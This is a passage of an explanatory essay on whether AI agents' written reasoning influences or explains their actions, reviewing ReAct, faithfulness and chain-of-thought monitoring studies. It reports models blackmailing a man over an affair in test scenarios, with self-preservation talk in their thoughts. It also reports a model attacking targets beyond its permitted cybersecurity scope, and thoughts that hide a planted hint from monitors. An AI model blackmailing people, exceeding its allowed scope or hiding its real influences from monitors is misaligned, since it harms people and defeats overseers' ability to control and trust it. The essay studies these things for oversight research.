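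Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model represents information more reliably than it uses it. Part of their evidence comes from another four-room layout, where a value model trained on the agent's activations predicted 45.4% of the agent's own moves. When the researchers trained it on the best moves instead, it got 96.0% right. The activations evidently contained enough information to choose well. But a classifier trained on correct answers can combine information in ways the agent never does, so the information may not have been in a form the agent could use to choose the best move.

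The researchers also examined three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When they asked about that direction in a separate query, the model correctly answered that it was blocked. But the question directed the model's attention to the wall, so the model may not have considered it when it moved. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap between beliefs and actions in strategic games, including for beliefs that the model had already stated.

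### Reasoning transplanted from another decision

Okcu and colleagues also combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted, and gave the move that belonged to the actual grid only 0.13 to 0.17. Even the first tenth of the reasoning had this effect. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

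The researchers found that adding a single sentence, which claimed that the model's second choice was the correct move, could change the model's decision. Even when the model had given its original choice a probability of at least 0.95, it switched to the suggested move in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases overall.

The model's move depends heavily on its reasoning text, which may leave out a fact the model could have reported. If there is a wall to the right and the model concludes that the agent should go right without checking for one, the agent walks into it. When reasoning about another grid is transplanted in, the model mostly acts on that reasoning, even though the correct grid is still in the prompt. Researchers can use probes to find out what information is available to the model and transplants to find out what controls its action.

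The text can have this effect without stating a decision. The researchers repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning and found that its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. They could identify an explicit written decision in 753 cases, and in nearly all of them the preference had settled before the model wrote that decision, by a median of 523 tokens. However, an inserted sentence can redirect the move.

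### Required thinking with a user

When an agent works with a user, success also depends on what the user decides, and the user can't see the agent's thoughts. *Thinking Is Not Telling* tested this by having a language model play retail customers, airline customers and a phone owner. Its February 2026 version covers seven models and two ways of requiring thoughts. The agent had to either call a "think" function before every message or other action, or write a thought before each action, as in ReAct.

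The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when agents had to think. The function-call results come from a revised version of the study, which ran five models three times on each task.

| Model | Function call, retail | Function call, airline | Function call, phone | Prefix, retail | Prefix, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −8.0 | +2.2 | −0.3 | −4.9 |
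| GPT-4.1 | −7.8 | +8.0 | −1.5 | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5 | −5.2 | −8.7 | +3.9 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −7.5 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −3.9 | +4.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.9 | −4.7 | −1.1 | −6.1 | +16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not in revised version | not in revised version | not in revised version | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | not in revised version | not in revised version | not in revised version | −31.8 | +6.0 |

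The function call lowered success in 10 of 15 comparisons. The average change was −4.4 points in retail, −2.8 in airline and +0.8 on the phone. (GPT-4.1's 11-point retail drop is in the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed.)

The ReAct-style prefix raised success in seven comparisons and lowered it in five. The largest changes may be due more to format than to thinking. Without a prefix, gpt-oss-120b completed only 16.5% of retail tasks in this test, compared with 63.8% in the function-call test. The evidence that requiring agents to think does harm therefore comes mainly from the function-call test.

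The study's explanation is that agents tell the user less when they think in private. A person counted the informative statements in 20 conversations with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found an average of 47.1 per conversation without thinking and 37.8 with it. GPT-4.1's counts for the same conversations showed a larger drop, from 47.8 to 32.5. The sample is small, with only ten conversations of each kind.

In one retail task, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order. The agent that isn't required to write thoughts explains that it can cancel only the whole order, and the customer decides to keep everything. The other agent writes a thought about confirming the refund method and the reason for the cancellation. It asks about both but doesn't mention that it can cancel only the whole order, and the customer agrees to a cancellation they wouldn't have wanted. The thought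 doesn't mention this rule either, so the agent was following an incomplete plan rather than withholding something it had worked out.

In the phone tasks, a short answer can fail even when it is correct. In one task, a user asks when Christmas Day is, and the agent that thinks first gives the right date. It fails because the user wanted to know how many days were left, and had instructions not to reveal that the date was 25 December. The other agent mentions that the Wi-Fi is off and offers to check, which happens to draw out the real question. A test like this rewards talkative agents even when a brief answer is reasonable.

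For the revised version, the researchers took failed runs and added the missing information to the agent's last message before it first changed any records. This corrected the change more often than adding length or thinking did. Missing information can therefore cause failures, but the experiment doesn't show that thinking caused the agent to leave it out.

The February version also reports results for a prompt telling agents to disclose as much as possible. Success rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points in retail and by 0 to 4 points in airline, where 4 points is two of the 50 tasks. None of these agents had to think first, so the result doesn't show whether disclosure reduces the harm from required thinking. The revised version reports that a disclosure prompt reduces that harm.

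### Judging that a tool is needed and calling it

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared 18 models' judgements with their actions on 1,076 tasks. They first asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it use any. In a separate run, they let it work freely and recorded the tools it called. Their directional gap is the percentage of tasks on which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage on which it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

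On tasks that strictly required tools, the gap was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B (43.87 − 1.29) and 1.96 points for the reasoning version (4.31 − 2.35). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mainly helps the model act on judgements that were already correct. The results for tasks that needed no tools complicate this interpretation. The table gives the percentage of tasks.

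| | Qwen3-235B, ordinary | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tools required, judged correctly | 97.1 | 96.5 |
| Tools required, acted correctly | 54.5 | 94.5 |
| No tools required, judged correctly | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| No tools required, acted correctly | 45.2 | 18.3 |

When no tool was necessary, the reasoning version was better at judging that but made more unnecessary calls. The simplest explanation for both changes in behaviour is that it calls tools more readily whatever the task. It still passed 93.2% of the tasks that needed no tool, compared with 90.5% for the ordinary version, so a success rate alone would have hidden the unnecessary calls.

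Other reasoning models also had large gaps. DeepSeek-R1's was 44.51 points on tasks that required tools, and GPT-5's was 72.55 on tasks that mixed steps with and without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking had a gap of 33.67 when no tool was necessary, because it often recognised that it didn't need a tool but called one anyway.

These gaps don't prove that a model ignored its thoughts. The judgement and the action came from separate runs, so the agent couldn't read its judgement when it acted. The ordinary and reasoning versions also differ in their training, not only in whether they write thoughts.

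### Influence and success are different quantities

An agent can fail because it ignores a correct thought or because it follows a bad one. The bandit agent correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite score but pressed green anyway, so it needed to use more of what it had written. The retail agent needed a better plan, because the one it wrote seems to have shaped its message, and the customer lost the order.

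A change in the success rate can't distinguish between these cases. If, out of N tasks, thoughts turn G failures into successes and L successes into failures, the rate changes by (G − L)/N, even though thoughts change the outcomes of G + L tasks.

With the think function, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 8.0 points on airline tasks and fell by 7.8 on retail tasks. These changes nearly cancel out when weighted equally, leaving an average gain of about 0.1 points. A reader who saw only that average might conclude that required thinking had no effect on this model.

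Changing part of the bandit agent's thought, as in the file-system task's swap, would measure the thought's influence on its actions more directly than the agent's score does. One could keep all the button scores and replace only the sentence that names the green button. If the agent then pressed an untried button, its action would depend on the written conclusion, and the step from the scores to that sentence would be the place to look for the mistake.

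## Whether an agent's thoughts can be read as its reasons

A thought can influence an action without giving the reason for it. Suppose the bandit agent always pressed the button named in the last sentence of its thought. That sentence would control the press, but a reader still wouldn't know why the agent had named that button. Yao and colleagues claimed more than influence when they wrote that people can inspect thoughts to understand the "decision basis" of an agent's actions.

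### Four claims and the evidence for each

Someone who reads thoughts as reasons may be relying on any of four claims.

| Claim | Experiment that could support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts raise success | Run the same tasks with and without thoughts | Success is no higher with thoughts |
| The content of a thought influences the action | Replace the thought and keep the examples and history fixed | The next action stays the same |
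| The thought gives what determined the action | Change something that may have determined the action, such as a hint | The action changes, but the thought gives some other reason |
| The thought leaves out nothing important | Repeat the previous test for many possible influences | One influence changes the action and never appears in the thought |

No experiment can fully establish the last claim, because there is always another influence to test, but finding one influence that the thoughts omit refutes it. Either the second or the third claim can be true without the other. In the file-system swap, false thoughts controlled whether the agent moved a file. A thought may also describe the agent's reason correctly but have no effect, if the model would have acted the same way without it.

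Researchers usually call a thought faithful if it meets the third claim. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a thought can be unfaithful, each with its own test. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the thought mentions it. The model may also need to write something even though the words don't reflect its computation. To test for this, researchers alter or remove the text and see whether performance drops as expected. Finally, the model may hide information in its choice of words, in which case rephrasing the thought should hurt performance.

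Even a faithful thought may not help its reader. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in code. When they removed a component of its internal activations that they had linked to identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components. This is modest evidence that the step described in the thoughts contributed to the answers.

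A jury of three OpenAI models then received the code, the thought, the model's answer and the correct answer. Its grade (correct, partly correct or incorrect) matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading everything as correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted a claim that null characters in a string made a program overrun its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

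Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" in a second sense in *Verify Before You Commit*, calling a step faithful if the evidence available to the agent supports it. In their example, an agent writes that a phrase reminds it of a particular book, doesn't verify the connection, and correctly answers "Animorphs". The step is unfaithful by their standard, but it may accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

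Yao and colleagues checked the thoughts for accuracy in this second sense. They read 50 runs in which ReAct had answered a trivia question correctly and found correct reasoning and facts in 94% of them, compared with 86% for a model that reasoned without looking anything up. However, an accurate thought can accompany an answer that the model reached in another way.

### Rescuing a run by editing two thoughts

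Yao and colleagues' more direct evidence comes from a household task that the agent was failing. A person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then succeeded. Yao and colleagues pointed out that the person would otherwise have had to type dozens of commands, and that an agent without thoughts would be hard to correct this way. They also suggested that such an edit can change the model's "internal belief" or its style of reasoning, but left systematic tests for later.

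The rescue gives the second claim some support, because the agent's commands changed with the text. It doesn't bear on the third, because an agent that follows whatever advice appears in its prompt might have followed the same hints if the game had printed them after a command. Moving the hints to the game's output would show whether it mattered that they were in a thought.

Handwritten edits can also make thoughts look less influential than they are. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in scenarios that can lead a model to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences into the model's thoughts that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other runs had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some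 eliminated the blackmail.

Macar and colleagues think that models tend to ignore or correct sentences they wouldn't have written. If editing a thought doesn't change the action, that is therefore weak evidence that thoughts don't matter. The file-system swap had a large effect even though the swapped-in thoughts came from another history, perhaps because the same model had written them for a history that differed in only one word.

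### Two positions on what thoughts mean

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the three critics of ReAct, has since made a broader argument with a group that also includes Bhambri. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that the text improves performance but deny that users can rely on its apparent meaning.

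Some of their evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included the steps of a standard search algorithm for each maze. When the researchers paired every maze with the steps for a different maze, the trained model still found correct paths at a high rate. Accuracy dipped only when the data mixed correct and swapped steps. They also report that people who saw a model's thoughts, or a summary of them, trusted its answers more, whether or not the answers were right.

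Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text works as an addition PA to the task prompt T that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

Nothing in this inequality requires PA to make sense to a person.

The maze result shows that a model can learn to benefit from text whose meaning is irrelevant to the problem, but not that other models use relevant text in the same way. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave five open models either their own thought about a multiple-choice question or an equally long thought about a different question. Compared with no thought, the models' own thoughts raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points, while thoughts about a different question changed it by −18 to +3 points. For these models, most of the benefit came from what the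 thought contained about the question.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers use automated monitors to read models' thoughts and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. A transformer can't do long serial computations without writing out intermediate steps, so on hard enough tasks some of its reasoning must pass through the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, but Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that relies on this habit less robust.

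They don't defend the fourth claim. They describe thoughts as incomplete and warn that a model can look harmless if it does its harmful reasoning internally. They also trust thoughts less when an ordinary model is prompted to produce them, as in the original ReAct experiments, because such thoughts are under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of the model's output.

The two groups agree that thoughts can omit things and that further reinforcement learning may make them less readable. They disagree mainly about how to use thoughts that still look readable. Korbak and colleagues want to monitor them as one safety layer among several. Kambhampati and colleagues would check the solution itself and fear that plausible text creates false confidence. The argument for monitoring is fairly weak for household games, because agents can complete many of the steps without writing a thought.

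### A copied thought can steer, and a true one can be idle

Even if Bhambri and colleagues are right that success depends mainly on similar examples, the examples may work partly through the thoughts. Let τ be the thought an agent writes after reading matching examples E, and τ′ the thought it writes after reading mismatched examples E′. With the history c held fixed, the effect of the mismatch on the probability of an action a has two parts:

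π(a | E, c, τ) − π(a | E′, c, τ′) = [π(a | E, c, τ) − π(a | E, c, τ′)] + [π(a | E, c, τ′) − π(a | E′, c, τ′)]

The first bracket is the part of the effect that passes through the thought, and the second is the part that reaches the action directly. Bhambri and colleagues measured the combined effect on success over whole runs. They would have seen the same drop in success whether all or none of the effect passed through the thoughts.

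The knife game shows how a copied thought could steer an agent. The agent listed likely places in the same form as the list in its example, and it found the knife only at the eleventh stop. Suppose someone had paused the run just after the agent wrote its list, moved the countertop with the knife to the front of the list, and named it as the place to start. If the agent had then gone straight there, it would have found the knife ten stops sooner, and the list would have determined its route even though the list's form came from an example.

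An agent's thought can be true without affecting what the agent does. Suppose an agent has to heat an egg and has read two examples in which the heating command comes right after the agent reaches the microwave. It arrives with its egg, writes "I need to heat the egg", and gives the heating command. If it gives the same command after someone deletes the thought or replaces it with advice to take a deep breath, the thought had no effect on that command.

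A thought can be an accurate account of the agent's reason even if writing it down didn't affect the action. The agent may have chosen the command because the task calls for a hot egg, or because that command came next in both examples. One could test this by keeping the examples and the history but changing the task to putting the egg on the table. If the agent still heated the egg, the examples determined the action, and the need for a hot egg wasn't the reason. If it went to the table, the original thought had given the right reason, even though the agent didn't need to write it down.

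### Whether the decision comes before the thought

If models settled on their actions before writing anything, their thoughts could at best report those choices accurately. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a 2026 conference paper, found signs of this in how open models from four families respond to requests they might refuse. A probe that read a model's internal activations at the first token of its thinking predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance, was about 90%.

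The probe result alone doesn't show that the model had already decided, because the activations at the first token also reflect the request, and a refusal is easy to predict when the request is plainly dangerous. Ri and colleagues' other findings are stronger evidence. Thinking after the first 20% of the thought rarely changed the decision. In at least 85% of the thoughts, wavering between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply had little or no influence on the response. However, the first 20% may still have mattered, and deciding whether to refuse differs from choosing the next step in a long task.

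On difficult questions, though, Ballon and colleagues' models can't have settled on all their answers at the start. They answered 31% to 42% of graduate-level science questions correctly without a thought and 49% to 73% with a complete one. Across their tests, the steepest gains came in the last 40% of the thought. Okcu and colleagues' grid-world agent fell between these extremes, since its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning.

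Macar and colleagues examined individual sentences in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Models in this scenario often write that they must protect themselves, so readers have taken self-preservation to be the motive. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 thoughts that had led to blackmail. They cut each thought off at each sentence in turn and had the model continue from there 100 times. Since a model may restate a deleted idea later, they repeated the process until the idea no longer reappeared.

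They then compared the outcomes with and without the sentence's content. If P(o) is the probability of outcome o with the content present and P′(o) the probability without it, the effect is

D = Σₒ P′(o) log [P′(o) / P(o)]

A value of 0 means that removing the content changed nothing. Statements about self-preservation scored about 0.001 to 0.003. If the logarithms are natural and there are two equally likely outcomes, 0.002 corresponds to a shift of only about three percentage points. These statements were also the easiest to remove. Planning sentences, such as one about emailing the man a threat, had larger effects.

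Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are after-the-fact justifications. They may be right, but the experiment tests the influence of the sentence, not of the motive. A model could take the threat to itself into account without writing about it, just as the agent with the egg could act on its task without restating it. Removing the threat from the scenario would test the motive more directly.

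Their experiment with hints shows how a thought can pass on an influence it doesn't mention. A reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions, each with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 thoughts that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the remark. They pasted longer and longer portions of each into a prompt without the remark. The model gave the professor's answer more often as it received more of the thought, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

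The content of these thoughts clearly influenced the answer, so the second claim holds for them. The fourth fails, because a reader would find a series of plausible steps with no mention of the professor. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The same method would suit the dispute about ReAct, with the worked examples in place of the remark. One could take the thoughts an agent wrote after reading one pair of examples, paste them into a prompt with another pair, and see how much of the first pair's influence remained.

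### Agents that learn to think in training

The agents that Bhambri and colleagues tested in 2024 took the form of their thoughts from examples in the prompt. The leading models of late 2026 instead learn to write thoughts during training. OpenAI, for instance, uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Many agents built on such models receive a description of their tools but no worked examples.

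Prompts without examples remove one part of the 2024 dispute, because the agent has no example thoughts to copy and nobody has to match examples to the task. Missing commands also matter less when the prompt describes the tools. The choice of examples still matters for agents that retrieve stored runs.

Agents may still be imitating examples, but from their training data rather than the prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that long thoughts help by bringing a new problem closer to the model's training data. If they are right, similarity still matters, but outsiders can't test its effect by swapping two examples, because they don't have the training data.

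It also remains open whether an agent's thoughts give the reasons for its actions. OpenAI had another model read the thoughts of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and answer questions about each model's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. This monitor generally did worse with Astra's thoughts than with Sol's, mostly because Astra's were shorter and more often empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when the thoughts were longer.

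Length didn't explain the gap in two of the tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions. OpenAI's changes to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the rationales in its thoughts looked independent of those changes. The third claim therefore fails here in a model that learned to think through training. In the health test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a reader could learn from the answer about an influence that the thought left out.

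Astra also depends less on written thoughts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without writing any reasoning, the model can complete half of tasks lasting about 15 to 40 minutes. Korbak and colleagues' strongest argument for monitoring applies to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer such tasks for Astra.

A relevant thought does not always restrain the model either. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute examined runs where Astra was especially likely to exceed the permitted scope. Astra considered the scope in its thoughts in all of them, but still often attacked targets outside it. A monitor could have used those thoughts as a warning, but they were not reliable evidence that Astra would respect the limits.

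Users of these models usually can't inspect the thoughts the way Yao and colleagues had in mind. In the 2022 experiments, the person and the model read the same text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the original thoughts of their main models, though they may show a summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation and changes of direction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers let qualified outsiders read the original text. They also found that none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.
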